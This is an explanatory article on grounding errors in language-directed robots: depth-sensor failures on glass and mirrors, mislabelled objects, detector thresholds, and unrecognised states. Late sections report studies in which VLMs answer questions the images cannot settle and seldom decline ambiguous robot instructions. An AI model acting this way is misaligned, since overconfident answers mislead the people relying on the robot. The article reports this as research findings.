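# Perception-grounding errors between language plans and the physical scene

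## How a robot turns an instruction into actions on real objects

Many robots now take instructions in ordinary language. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, turns a request into a list of steps, and motion software carries out the steps with an arm and a gripper. For this to work, each word in the plan has to be linked to a particular object, place or condition in the room. Roboticists call this link grounding, and a grounding error occurs when the link is missing, leads to the wrong thing, or is no longer true. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh et al., 2025) gives the example of a robot told to put the knives in the dishwasher in a kitchen that has no dishwasher. If the model includes a dishwasher in the plan anyway, the robot may put the knives in an empty cabinet or try to press buttons on a bare wall.

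The problem is older than language models. Stevan Harnad described it in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem, which *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (2024) summarises as mapping the symbols of a formal system, or the words of an utterance, to sensing and movement. Coradeschi and Saffiotti later addressed the part that every robot with a symbolic component has to solve. In *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, they defined anchoring as creating and maintaining the link between the symbol for a physical object and the sensor data from that object. The robot has to find the object, track it while it is in view, and find it again after losing sight of it.

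Suppose a person tells a home robot, "Bring me the water from the counter." A clear bottle of cleaning fluid is on the counter, and a clear bottle of water may or may not be beside it. The person assumes the water is there and doesn't mention the cleaning fluid, so the robot has to use its sensors and software to determine whether there is any water, which bottle holds it, and where that bottle is.

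### From camera image to movement

In a modular system, separate programs handle perception, planning and motion, and each passes its result to the next. Perception starts with an RGB-D image, which holds a colour and a distance for every pixel. A detector searches the colour image and returns a box, a label and a confidence score for each object it finds. Some detectors choose labels from a fixed list. Open-vocabulary detectors accept free text such as "clear water bottle", turn the text and regions of the image into lists of numbers (embeddings), and return the regions whose embeddings best match that of the text. A segmentation model may then trim the box to a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object.

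The robot uses the distances to convert this region of the image into a position in the room. Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, built a robot that pours liquids and solids from one container into another. Their software takes the median distance inside each box, which reduces the effect of stray readings, and converts the resulting point from the camera's coordinates to the robot's using $p_{robot} = R\,p_{camera} + t$. The rotation $R$ and the shift $t$ describe the camera's orientation and position relative to the arm, and an engineer measures both beforehand with a printed calibration board. An error in the distance or the calibration therefore gives the robot the wrong position for the object but doesn't change its label.

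The robot stores labels and positions in the world state, its record of which objects exist, where they are and what condition they are in. It needs this record because objects continue to exist when they go out of view. Liang, Choi and Kwok (2021) base their tracking method on this point in *Maintaining a Reliable World Model using Action-aware Perceptual Anchoring*. *Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning via Hardware-Aware LLM-VLM Integration for Grounded Robotic Manipulation* (Tankersley, Amiri Golilarz and Korivand, 2026) describes a detailed record for a simulated tabletop arm. The system gives each object a stable identifier and stores its labels, colour, shape, box, mask and approximate position, along with whether it is visible and how the arm could get at it (from above, from the side, or only after another look).

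A planner works with statements, so some rule has to convert measurements into statements. In *Learning from Implicit Information in Natural Language Instructions for Robotic Manipulations* (2019), for example, a certain peak in an object's colour histogram becomes the word "red", and the system stores the word and the sensor data together under a time and a name such as mug-2. "Red" is a predicate here, a true-or-false statement about the scene. Other predicates relate two things, as `on(bottle_1, counter)` does. *Symbolic Learning and Reasoning with Noisy Data for Probabilistic Anchoring* (2020) calls the conversion rule a predicate grounding relation. It pairs each predicate with a measurable attribute and the values of that attribute that fit the predicate.

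Predicates also describe what actions require and what they change. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) builds on STRIPS, a planning formalism from 1971 that defines a problem as $\langle F, I, A, G \rangle$, where F is the predicates, I the initial state, A the actions and G the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which should hold after it. For the bottles, `pick(b)` might require `on(b, counter)`, `reachable(b)` and `gripper_empty`. Its effects make `holding(b)` true and make `on(b, counter)` and `gripper_empty` false. The goal is for the person to have some b for which `contains(b, water)` holds. Many traditional systems add the closed-world assumption, under which anything not known to be true counts as false, so they plan as if a bottle that the detector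 missed did not exist.

The planner receives the instruction and a text summary of the world state. In Hong and colleagues' system, the language model gets object identifiers, object classes and the robot's own state, but no image. If the detector has labelled the cleaning fluid "water", the planner has no information it could use to correct the mistake. The planner outputs a symbolic plan, a list of named actions on named objects: `go_to(counter)`, `pick(water_bottle)`, `go_to(user)`, `hand_over(water_bottle)`. Tankersley and colleagues restrict their planner's output to fields such as the object to move, the target, a preferred side of approach and objects to avoid, and a validator rejects any plan that contains coordinates, gripper widths or a claim of success. Such a plan can list the cleaning fluid as an object to avoid, while ordinary geometric code calculates how far the arm stays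 from it.

Next the system binds each name in the plan to one entry in the world state. The software of Tankersley and colleagues first tries explicit references in the command and existing identifiers, then labels, colour, shape, mask and depth. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, may break a tie but cannot overrule the geometry. The system of Hong and colleagues checks that every identifier in a command exists in the recorded scene, and rejects the command otherwise. When two cups fit the word "cup", it asks the user which one, and it halts if the ambiguity remains. These safeguards can still accept the wrong object, because `bottle_1` exists in the record whether it holds water or cleaning fluid. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that perception may associate similar-looking containers with the wrong words.

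The robot passes the bound name to a skill, a short motor behaviour such as picking up one object. A pick consists of approach, grasp, lift and retreat. In Hong and colleagues' system, a motion planner checks the whole movement for reach and collisions before the arm starts. The planner uses the recorded scene, which represents each container as a simple cylinder. If the record has a bottle in the wrong place, the collision check uses that wrong position.

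Then the camera takes a new image and the cycle begins again. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes physical interaction as a closed loop because each action changes both the scene and what the robot can observe next. It warns that a command does not guarantee its effect, so a system that records "cup held" without confirming the grasp can base later plans on a false record. In Tankersley and colleagues' design, the executor updates the record after a failed grasp or placement and sends the planner a symbolic description of the failure. The planner's revised plan must pass the same validator.

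### Models without a readable plan

A vision-language-action model (VLA) replaces most of this chain with a learned model that produces robot motions directly from images and an instruction. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* describes a spectrum with modular systems towards one end and VLAs towards the other. At the modular end, people map language to a formal representation they define by hand, which makes meanings precise and could allow formal safety guarantees. At the VLA end, the model maps language to high-dimensional vectors that translate directly into low-level control, so nobody has to write the vocabulary.

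This difference affects how easily an engineer can trace a fault. If a modular system fetches cleaning fluid instead of water, the engineer can open the world state, find `bottle_1` under the label "water", and trace the fault to the detector. With a plain VLA, the engineer has a recording of the arm moving smoothly to the wrong bottle. The cause could be the visual interpretation, an ambiguous phrase, an invalid action, a mismatch with the hardware or the dynamics of the movement. Tankersley and colleagues argue that the tight coupling of these functions makes it hard to tell which. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) classifies such cases by behaviour alone, as "instruction adherence failures", in which the robot's motions are valid but it selects the wrong object, relation or order.

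Some VLAs do produce text between the instruction and the motion. Gao and colleagues cite π0.5, which predicts a subtask such as "pick up the plate" before it generates the motion, and Gemini Robotics 1.5, which interleaves actions with reasoning in natural language. This probably helps more with planning than with grounding, because the text "pick up the water bottle" is the same whichever of the two bottles the arm then approaches. *FIT-MAC* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2026) puts explicit stages back around an unchanged VLA. One component matches each phrase in the instruction to a visible object, and another monitors during execution whether that match still fits the scene.

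### What counts as a grounding error

Grounding maps each symbol in a plan, at a given step, to an entity in the scene and to that entity's state and place. In the notation of Azran and colleagues, $w$ is the physical configuration of the robot and the objects, and $\sigma(w)$ is the set of predicates that are true in it. A researcher scoring a system may have $\sigma(w)$, but the robot has only an estimate, $\hat{s}$, which is its world state. A step is well grounded when every name in it leads to the object that the instruction means and its preconditions hold in $\sigma(w)$, not just in $\hat{s}$, at the moment of action.

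A plan is linked to the room through the record of the scene, and errors can arise between the plan and the record or between the record and the room. Chakraborty and colleagues use a definition of hallucination that concerns the link between plan and record. Under it, a hallucination occurs if the output mentions an object that the scene description does not support, or a state outside the permitted ones. A plan to fetch `bottle_1` passes this test even if `bottle_1` is cleaning fluid that the detector has mislabelled. *OntoPlan* (2026) describes a system that uses one symbolic vocabulary for the scene, the plan and the effects of actions, which keeps the plan consistent with the record. Its evaluation assumes that the record is complete and fully observable, so errors between the record and the room cannot arise there.

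The tie can fail in six ways, each of which could happen at the counter.

| Failure | What is wrong | With the two bottles |
|---|---|---|
| No referent | Nothing in the scene fits the symbol | There is no water, and the plan still contains `pick(water_bottle)` |
| Wrong referent | The symbol leads to another object | Both bottles are there, and `water_bottle` leads to the cleaning fluid |
| Wrong state | Right object, false condition | The record has the water bottle closed, but its cap is off and it spills |
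| Wrong location | Right object, false position | The record puts the water bottle a few centimetres too far back, and the arm knocks it over |
| Outdated record | The entry was true earlier | Someone has swapped the bottles since the last camera image |
| Right referent, impossible action | This robot cannot do this step with this object now | The water stands behind the cleaning fluid, where the gripper cannot get at it |

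The boundaries between these errors are less clear than they look in a table. If someone asks for water, the counter holds only cleaning fluid, and the software picks the closest match, a missing referent becomes a wrong one, and the person receives a bottle of cleaning fluid. Stopping and reporting that there was no water would have done no harm. The type of error also depends on the vocabulary. If "water bottle" is a class of object, mistaking cleaning fluid for water is a wrong referent. If the object is a bottle and its contents are a predicate, the same mistake is a wrong state. The term misidentification covers both, since it means giving a real object the wrong label, identity or state.

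A failed search is also weak evidence that the object is absent. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) gives several reasons why a robot may fail to find its target: the object is absent, the object is hidden, the light is too dim, or the instruction uses a name outside the robot's label set. The symbol lacks a referent only when the object is absent. Azran and colleagues describe a planner that works from the current image and keeps trying, without success, to reach a bowl inside a closed cabinet. In their other example, the VLM mistakes a radio behind the gripper for a book in the robot's grasp. This adds a false `holding(book)` to the state, and the robot sets off for the shelf without the book.

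Unlike the other failures, an impossible action can occur even when the plan has the object's name, location and condition right. The error is in the affordance, meaning what this robot can do with this object in its present situation. Systems such as SayCan are designed to catch these errors by estimating the probability that a skill will succeed from the present state.

### Planning errors and execution errors

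In a planning error, the facts are right but the steps are wrong. For example, the world state lists the water bottle correctly, but the plan sends the robot to the user before it has picked anything up. In an execution error, the facts, steps and target are all right but the movement fails, as when the gripper closes on the water bottle and the bottle slips. In a grounding error, the facts are wrong, so a plan whose steps follow correctly from those facts can still fail, as happened on the service robot in *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026).

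Not all researchers divide failures this way. *Guardian* (2025) separates planning errors, where the system breaks the task down incorrectly, from execution errors, where it does not complete a step. "Wrong object manipulated" appears in both lists because a plan can name the wrong object, and an arm can pick up the wrong object even when the plan is correct. Li and colleagues distinguish target failures, where incorrect grounding directs the robot to the wrong object before the grasp, from execution failures, where the target is right but control fails during grasping, transport or placement. Their division is closer to the one used here, though it does not cover planning errors.

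The same visible failure can belong to different error categories depending on its cause. Gao and colleagues consider a gripper that closes without securing a cup, and list a stale position estimate, an unsuitable grasp and late execution as possible causes. The miss is a grounding error if the position estimate was stale, but an execution error if the robot located the cup correctly and used an unsuitable grasp.

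*I-FailSense* (2025) points out that a monitor can often detect control errors, such as a missed grasp, without interpreting meaning, because the gripper is empty, whereas detecting a wrong object requires comparing the instruction with what the robot did. If the robot picks up the cleaning fluid by mistake, but holds it firmly and carries it level to the user, checks on contact, grip force and motion will all pass.

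## Sensing transparent, reflective and cluttered scenes

Depth cameras measure most of a kitchen well, but they often fail on a clear bottle. Glass, clear plastic, polished metal and mirrors bend or reflect light in ways the camera's software doesn't account for. A detector may still recognise the bottle in the colour image, so the robot can have the right label but the wrong position.

### How depth cameras measure distance

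A stereo camera takes two images through lenses a known distance apart, and its software searches for the same point in both. A near point shifts more between the two images than a far one. If the lenses are $B$ apart, the focal length is $f$ pixels and the shift (called disparity) is $d$ pixels, the distance is $Z = fB/d$. A structured-light camera replaces one of the lenses with a projector that casts a known infrared pattern, and calculates distance from where each part of the pattern appears in the image. Some cameras that roboticists use, including Intel's RealSense D435, combine the two methods, using the projected pattern to give plain surfaces texture that the stereo software can match. A time-of-flight camera sends out light and measures the delay $\Delta t$ before it returns, often from the light's shift in phase, which gives $Z = c\,\Delta t/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light.

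These methods work best on matt surfaces, which scatter light in all directions. Glass lets most light through and reflects some in a narrow beam. *ClearGrasp* (Sajjan, Moore and colleagues, 2019) describes two resulting errors. Bright highlights tend to leave holes in the depth image, where the camera returns no distance. Elsewhere, light passes through the object and reflects off the background, so the camera returns the background's distance. The second error is harder to catch because the reading looks normal.

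Stereo software makes the second error when it matches the tile pattern seen through a bottle. According to *Booster* (2023), a benchmark of depth estimation on transparent and reflective surfaces, stereo networks are very likely to match background pixels this way, which gives too small a disparity and therefore too large a distance. Projecting a pattern onto the scene may not help. In *Dex-NeRF*, Ichnowski, Kerr and colleagues (2021) saw no difference on transparent objects with a RealSense camera's projector on or off.

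In a time-of-flight camera, light from the front of a bottle of water and light from the wall behind it can reach the same pixel, and the camera may record a distance at which there is nothing. The same thing happens at the edges of ordinary objects, where *Commodity RGB-D Sensors* (2019) calls the results "flying pixels". The water adds another error because light travels about a quarter slower in water than in air. Seven centimetres of water makes the wall seem roughly two centimetres further away.

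A polished steel cup can reflect the projected pattern away from the lens and leave a hole in the depth image. Its highlights also move across the surface as the viewpoint changes, which can mislead stereo matching. With a flat mirror, the software may match the two images perfectly and still compute the wrong depth. The reflection of a bottle 30 cm in front of the mirror appears 30 cm behind it, so triangulation places it there. The robot's map then contains a second bottle in free space where there is a wall. In *Booster*, the average error of a leading stereo network was about three times as large on mirrors as on transparent surfaces.

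*MIR-Depth* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measured depth errors on 23,524 test images from TransCG, a dataset of transparent objects photographed with two models of RealSense depth camera. The cameras returned no depth for 19% of the pixels on the objects, and the remaining readings were wrong by 32 mm on average.

### From a bad reading to a failed grasp

Suppose the water bottle is 60 cm from the camera and the kitchen wall is 25 cm behind it. The detector draws its box correctly, but most of the depth readings inside the box come from the wall. Taking their median, as the pouring robot described earlier does, therefore gives 85 cm, the distance to the wall rather than the bottle.

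The error also shifts the bottle's estimated position sideways. A pixel gives only a direction, and the software uses the depth $Z$ to decide how far along that direction the object is. An object that appears $u$ pixels to the right of the image centre has a sideways position of $X = uZ/f$. With $f = 600$ and $u = 150$, the bottle is 15 cm to the right at its true depth and about 21 cm to the right at the false one. The world state therefore places the bottle against the wall, 25 cm too far back and 6 cm too far to the right.

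The label and the plan, `pick(water_bottle)`, are both correct. The path also passes the collision check, because the record shows nothing where the bottle stands. The arm may knock the bottle over, or the gripper may miss it and close on nothing. With an overhead camera, the false reading is the distance to the counter, so the gripper can go down too far. Fu and colleagues saw this when they gave depth images from three older methods to grasp-planning software, which proposed gripper positions that collided with the table or missed the hollow of a container.

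A transparent object can also cause a collision when it isn't the target. In *StereoPolicy* (2026), a glass cup partly or completely disappeared from the depth video and the reconstructed scene while a robot held it in the air. A motion planner that relies on such a reconstruction can't account for the missing parts of the cup, so it could move the cup into a shelf.

### Clutter

Clutter causes errors even when every object is opaque. One cause is occlusion, where one object hides all or part of another. Structured-light cameras have an additional blind area because the projector and the lens are in different positions. *Kinect Range Sensing* (2015) explains that the projector's light doesn't reach some areas beside an object's edge, so the pixels there have no depth reading. Surfaces at a very flat angle to the camera can also return no depth reading.

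Crowded objects are also hard to separate. If the segmentation model draws one outline around two touching bottles, the gripper goes to the calculated centre, which is in the gap between them. If a mug hides the middle of a bottle, the model may draw two outlines and add two objects to the world state. Transparent objects make this worse because their edges are faint and other edges show through them. Fu and colleagues found that an earlier depth method merged the boundaries of neighbouring transparent objects. ClearGrasp sometimes gave arbitrary depths to a partly hidden bottle, and under bright directional light it mistook the shadows of transparent objects for additional transparent objects.

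Small objects give the software little data. In the camera of the worked example, an object 2 cm wide at a distance of one metre covers only 12 pixels, and a few flying pixels along its edges can shift its estimated position. Low contrast similarly reduces the information in the colour image, where a clear bottle in front of a pale wall may have almost no visible outline.

*LENS* (2026) proposes simplifying the image before a VLA receives it. A language model selects the objects that matter for the task, and the software paints out the others to remove distractions that could lead the VLA to an implausible action. But the painted-out objects are still in the physical scene, so another part of the system has to keep the arm away from them.

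### Correcting the depth image

Depth completion estimates the missing or false distances from the colour image and from the readings that are still usable. ClearGrasp was an early version for transparent objects, and it works in four steps:

1. One neural network marks every pixel that belongs to a transparent surface, and the software deletes the depth readings there, including those that look normal.
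2. A second network estimates which way the surface faces at each pixel. Highlights and distortions reveal this more reliably than they reveal distance.
3. A third network finds the edges where depth jumps and the edges where an object touches another surface.
4. An optimiser fills in the deleted region by minimising $E = \lambda_D E_D + \lambda_S E_S + \lambda_N E_N B$. The first term keeps the result close to the remaining readings, the second keeps neighbouring depths similar, and the third makes the surface agree with the estimated directions. The factor $B$ weakens the third term at depth jumps.

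To measure the true depth, Sajjan and colleagues replaced each transparent object with an identical copy spray-painted with a stone texture. When they skipped the step of deleting false readings, the typical error rose from 38 to 54 mm. In tests on piles of three to five transparent objects, with 50 attempts per condition, the method raised the grasping success rate from 64% to 86% with a suction gripper and from 12% to 72% with a two-finger gripper.

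Depth-completion methods designed for opaque scenes can't correct false readings, because they treat every reading as reliable and fill only the holes. Fu and colleagues tested two of them on TransCG. One left the false readings unchanged, and the other corrected fewer than 1% of those that were wrong by more than 20 mm. Their own method first estimates the depth at each pixel, then compares possible distances over one wide range and two narrow ones. It uses the camera's reading as evidence in this comparison, without having to match it. The method corrected 90% of the large errors and reduced the average error of the existing readings from 32 to 5.6 mm.

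Fu and colleagues got these results on new scenes from the dataset they used to train the method. On four other datasets, without further training, its average error was between 33 and 122 mm. In a kitchen that differs from the training data, the errors could therefore again be large enough to make a grasp fail. The method also can't recover what the image doesn't show, such as the far side of a bottle.

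In learned stereo, engineers train a network on pairs of images with known depth, hoping it learns to use the highlights and edges of the glass instead of matching the background. *StereoPolicy* skips the depth image and gives both images directly to the network that controls the robot. Its robot did better than the methods it was compared with at hanging a glass cup on a rack, but it succeeded in only 3 of 20 trials, so glass remained difficult even without a faulty depth image.

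### More viewpoints and touch

The reflections on a transparent bottle and the background seen through it change when the camera moves, but the bottle stays in the same place. Ichnowski and colleagues used this in Dex-NeRF, which builds on neural radiance fields (NeRF). A NeRF is a neural network trained on many photographs of one scene. For any point in space, it gives a density, which indicates whether something is there, and a colour that can depend on the viewing direction, so a highlight can be visible from one side and not from another while the density at that point stays the same.

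Depth from a NeRF is usually the average of the distances along a line of sight, weighted by how likely the line is to end at each point. When a glass bottle stands in front of a wall, some of the weight falls on the bottle and some on the wall, so the average falls between them. Dex-NeRF instead takes the first point where the density exceeds a threshold, and that point is on the front of the glass. The threshold needs tuning because a low value produces noise and a high one produces holes. Extra lamps improved the result by creating more highlights.

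Dex-NeRF succeeded in 58 of 60 grasps on transparent objects, with ten attempts on each of six objects, while grasps planned from a high-precision PhoXi depth camera failed every time. However, Dex-NeRF needed a still scene and accurately known camera positions, and each of the published datasets has more than 70 views. The method therefore suits a fixed workstation better than a kitchen, where someone may move an object while the robot is taking pictures.

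A home robot could still take a second or third view before it reaches for the bottle. Readings from a wall seen through the bottle will usually place the bottle in different positions from different views, and this mismatch is a sign that the readings may be wrong.

Touch doesn't depend on light. *TransDex* (2026) combines touch sensors on a robot hand with a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene. When the researchers removed the touch data, the robot could no longer grasp the object in a pouring task. But touch provides information only after contact, so the initial visual estimate must be accurate enough for the fingers to reach the object without knocking it over.

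### Grasping tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies usually run the same robot twice, once with the camera's raw depth and once with corrected depth. *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used an Orbbec Gemini 335 camera and a multi-fingered hand. Its model, from the company Robbyant, learns from the holes in real cameras' depth images. *Diffusion Knows Transparency* (2025) adapts a video-generating model to estimate depth from colour images, and uses a printed tag to convert the result into real distances. Its robot picked up transparent, shiny and matt objects from three kinds of table. *HDCNet* (2025) tested nine transparent and reflective objects with five attempts each. *TransGraspNet* (2026) tested a system for transparent laboratory equipment.

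| Study | Object or surface | Raw depth | Corrected depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Transparent cup | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| | Transparent storage box | Not graspable | 10 of 20 |
| | Stainless steel cup | 13 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| | Toy car | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| *Diffusion Knows Transparency* | Mixed objects, translucent table | 47% | 80% |
| | Mixed objects, reflective table | 18% | 59% |
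| | Mixed objects, matt table | 56% | 81% |
| *HDCNet* | Transparent and reflective objects | 15.6% | 75.6% |
| *TransGraspNet* | Laboratory equipment, simple scenes | – | 48 of 50 |
| | Laboratory equipment, hard scenes | – | 43 of 50 |

Corrected depth helped in every direct comparison. These results are less useful for comparing transparent objects with opaque ones. With raw depth, Tan and colleagues' robot did worse on the toy car, the only test object that was neither transparent nor reflective, than on the transparent cup. The car's shape may be harder to grasp. A fair comparison would use two objects of the same shape, one clear and one painted, as Sajjan and colleagues did when they measured depth.

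The table under the object also matters. In *Diffusion Knows Transparency*, a robot using raw depth succeeded in 56% of attempts on a matt table but only 18% on a reflective one, with the same range of objects. A robot could therefore have trouble even with an opaque mug on a polished worktop.

Success rates from different studies aren't directly comparable, because the robots, objects and criteria differ. *SR3D* (2025) counts a grasp as successful only if the robot holds the object above the table for about five seconds, whereas Ichnowski and colleagues required only a lift. The samples are also small, so the difference between 12 and 16 successes in 20 could easily be chance. The improvement is more convincing when the three objects with both results are combined (34 of 60 against 49 of 60).

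### VLAs and language-directed robots

Few studies have tested VLAs on transparent objects. The most detailed is *SEVO* (Fang, Zhuang and Miao, 2026), which trained a small VLA called SmolVLA to pick up clear water bottles. The robot had colour cameras but no depth sensor. In 100 trials per condition, SmolVLA succeeded 70% of the time in the room where the researchers had collected the training data, but only 35% of the time in unfamiliar rooms with similar dark floors.

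Fang and colleagues then added a red lamp, a detector that coloured the bottle yellow in the image, and training examples with varied backgrounds. Success rose to 83% in the original room and 75% in the unfamiliar ones, and the varied backgrounds contributed most. In a laboratory with a white floor, success was still only 5%. The yellow overlay improved the success rate only slightly, but without it the robot also picked up other reflective objects, which is a grounding error. They didn't test an opaque bottle, so their results don't show how much of the difficulty came from transparency. The instruction was always the same, so the robot never had to use language to choose between two bottles.

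*GuidedVLA* (2026) describes how π0, a widely used VLA, sometimes reached for empty space beside its target. This happened most clearly with small household objects and became worse with transparent laboratory glassware.

Work on language-directed robots with separate planning is also at an early stage. *DeLTa* (2025) describes a system that manipulates transparent objects using language instructions and a video of a person doing the task. Its authors believe it is the first to handle long, precise tasks of this kind.

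### What the planner could know about depth

A language model that plans from a text summary might receive these two entries:

- `mug_1: mug, on counter, position (0.05, 0.60)`
- `bottle_1: water bottle, on counter, position (0.21, 0.85)`

The first position could come from hundreds of consistent readings and the second from a wall seen through a bottle. Both appear in the same form in the text, which gives the planner no basis for treating them differently. If the summary contains only names, it omits even the suspicious position next to the wall. A detector's confidence score doesn't solve the problem, because it measures how well the colour image fits the label "water bottle" and doesn't account for distance.

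The world state could include a separate confidence value for each object's position. If the value for `bottle_1` is low, the planner could add a step to look from another side, choose a slower approach with touch sensing, or ask the person to move the bottle. It would probably be safer to enforce the most important rule in ordinary code, so that the pick skill cannot start below a set confidence, whatever the language model has planned.

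The simplest such value, the share of an object's pixels that have a depth reading, would be misleading for glass. In the TransCG images, 81% of the pixels on transparent objects had readings, but those readings were wrong by 32 mm on average. Fu and colleagues point out that even a perfect outline of the object can't show which of its readings are reliable.

A better value could combine several signs of trouble: a network has marked the surface as transparent, the corrected depth differs greatly from the camera's reading, or two viewpoints give different positions. Fu and colleagues' method also calculates how strongly the evidence favours one distance over the others at each pixel. The method uses this measure to refine the depth, and a designer could also pass it to the world state. Engineers would first have to check it against measured errors in kitchens unlike those in the training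 data, where the network could assign high confidence to a wrong distance. Even a reliable position would not show whether the bottle contains water or cleaning fluid.

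## Recognising the wrong object or the wrong state

In a missed detection, the recognition software returns nothing for an object in view. In a false detection, it draws a box where there is no object, for instance around a reflection. In a wrong-label detection, the box surrounds a real object but has the wrong name. If a person asks a robot for water and the software misses the bottle, the person goes without a drink. Labelling cleaning fluid "water bottle" is more dangerous, because the person may drink it.

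### Matching words to regions of the image

Open-vocabulary detectors compare the embeddings of a phrase and an image region by how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Many systems build on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions so that matching pairs get similar vectors. For a region vector $v$ and a text vector $t$, the cosine similarity is

$$s = \frac{v \cdot t}{\|v\|\,\|t\|}$$

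Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Detectors usually then pass this value through a learned layer, which gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software returns the region with the highest score, often only if that score exceeds a threshold.

This invented example uses vectors of two numbers, though real ones have hundreds. Suppose "water bottle" becomes (0.8, 0.6), and there is no water on the counter. All the vectors have length 1, so the similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

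| Region | Vector | Similarity to "water bottle" |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle of cleaning fluid | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Mug | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| Toaster | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |

The best match is the cleaning fluid. If a water bottle with the vector (0.96, 0.28) were there, it would score 0.94 and the robot would choose correctly. Without it, software that always takes the best match returns the cleaning fluid, because it cannot return "none".

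A threshold of 0.85 would reject the cleaning fluid here. But scores vary with light, angle and packaging, and a half-hidden water bottle might score only 0.78. Suppose an engineer tries three thresholds in ten kitchens that have water and ten that have only cleaning fluid (these numbers are also invented):

| Threshold | Finds the water | Accepts the cleaning fluid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
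| 0.80 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.90 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Raising the threshold removes false matches but causes more misses, and no setting gets both columns right.

The score also depends on factors that have little to do with whether the match is correct, such as the object's size in the image. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (Soon and Hsieh, 2026) tested three detectors on photographs of everyday objects. One of them, Grounding DINO, gave an average score of 0.18 to objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and 0.52 to those larger than 96 by 96. A threshold of 0.476 still found half of the large objects, but the threshold had to drop to 0.129 to find half of the small ones. A robot using a threshold of 0.3 could therefore recognise a bottle from beside the counter but miss it from the doorway, where it looks smaller.

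An object's position in the image can also affect whether a detector finds it. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) inserted objects at different points in street photographs, and Grounding DINO often missed them in particular areas. A detector may therefore find an object in a second view that it missed in the first.

### Lookalikes, duplicates and negation

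Long descriptions don't always help detectors tell similar products apart. *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* (2025) describes tests on packaged goods in which detectors produced false bounding boxes because they matched individual words rather than the whole description. The first three words of "clear plastic bottle of drinking water" would also fit a clear plastic bottle of cleaning fluid.

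*From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested segmentation models on 2,146 photographs, each edited to keep an object's outline but give it a misleading surface, setting or material. The researchers prompted the models with the object's correct name and with a plausible but false one, such as "polar bear" for a teddy bear in the snow. Grounded SAM 2, which combines a text-driven detector with a segmentation model, accepted 94.5% of the false names. SAM 3, which first estimates whether the named object is in the image, accepted 21.2%.

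SAM 3 did much worse when the material had changed, as when a living dove became a crystal sculpture. It accepted 66% of the false names in that group. In most of its errors, the mask fitted the object, so a well-fitted mask is not evidence that the name is right.

When a scene contains several identical items, the phrase fits all of them, and the similarity scores give no good basis for choosing one. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, gave six VLMs images from five robotics datasets, along with instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. When an instruction fitted several objects, the models declined to go ahead only 2.6% of the time. A robot can ask which object the user means only if its software registers more than one candidate.

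A model can identify the wrong object even from a precise description. In *Point What You Mean* (2025), VLMs located the described object in about 70% of cluttered scenes and 60% of grid layouts. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) describes a system that highlights the user's own object in the camera image before a VLA reaches for it. In one simulated test, the robot failed in 37.6% of 1,685 attempts. Highlighting the wrong object caused 13.1% of those failures, and poor manipulation caused the rest.

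Models can also fail to handle negation. The phrase "the cup that is not chipped" contains both "cup" and "chipped", so a model can match it to a chipped cup. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested models on 79,000 examples in 18 kinds of task and often found performance no better than chance. Larger models are not reliably better. In *NegVQA* (2025), a test of 20 VLMs, performance first fell and then rose as model size increased.

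*What "Not" to Detect* (2025) presents a method that improves object detection from negated phrases. But with the most complex phrases, the detector still tended to return objects that matched only the main noun when nothing in the image fitted the whole phrase. To find a cup that is not chipped, a more cautious design would search for "cup", check each result for a chip, and apply the "not" in ordinary code. Its accuracy would then depend on how well the software recognises a chip.

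### Contents and states

Water and a clear cleaning fluid can look identical in a colour image. The software can then use only the bottle's shape and label to identify the liquid, and someone may have refilled the bottle. No threshold can correct this, because the image doesn't show which liquid is inside. The robot needs either other evidence, such as a record of who filled the bottle, or a rule to treat any unlabelled liquid as unknown.

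VLMs often answer questions even when the images they are given don't contain the answer. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, showed models video of indoor scenes and asked questions that could not be answered from it. Some could be answered only by physical action, such as finding out what was inside a closed box. People declined to answer these 98.7% of the time, compared with 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.1% for GPT-5.

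Some states, like contents, can't be determined from appearance. A hot pan can look like a cold one, and a locked door like an unlocked one, so the robot needs a temperature sensor or has to try the handle. Yeke and colleagues examined GPT-5.4's responses to instructions it should have declined. In 188 cases, the model proposed a physical test, such as squeezing or lifting an object, although the robot lacked the sensor to interpret the result.

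Other states are visible but hard to recognise. *STATUS Bench* (Ukai, Kurita and Inoue, 2025) tests eight VLMs on 404 pairs of images from first-person video. Each pair shows the same object in two states. The models had to choose the right description for an image, choose the right image for a description, and name the change between the two images. GPT-4o, the best model, chose the right description 64.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It answered every question about a pair correctly in only 10.9% of cases, where guessing would give 1.6%.

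Changes of position, such as a door opening, were easier than changes of function, such as a light turning on. GPT-4o was fully consistent on 17.4% of position changes and 5.6% of function changes. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

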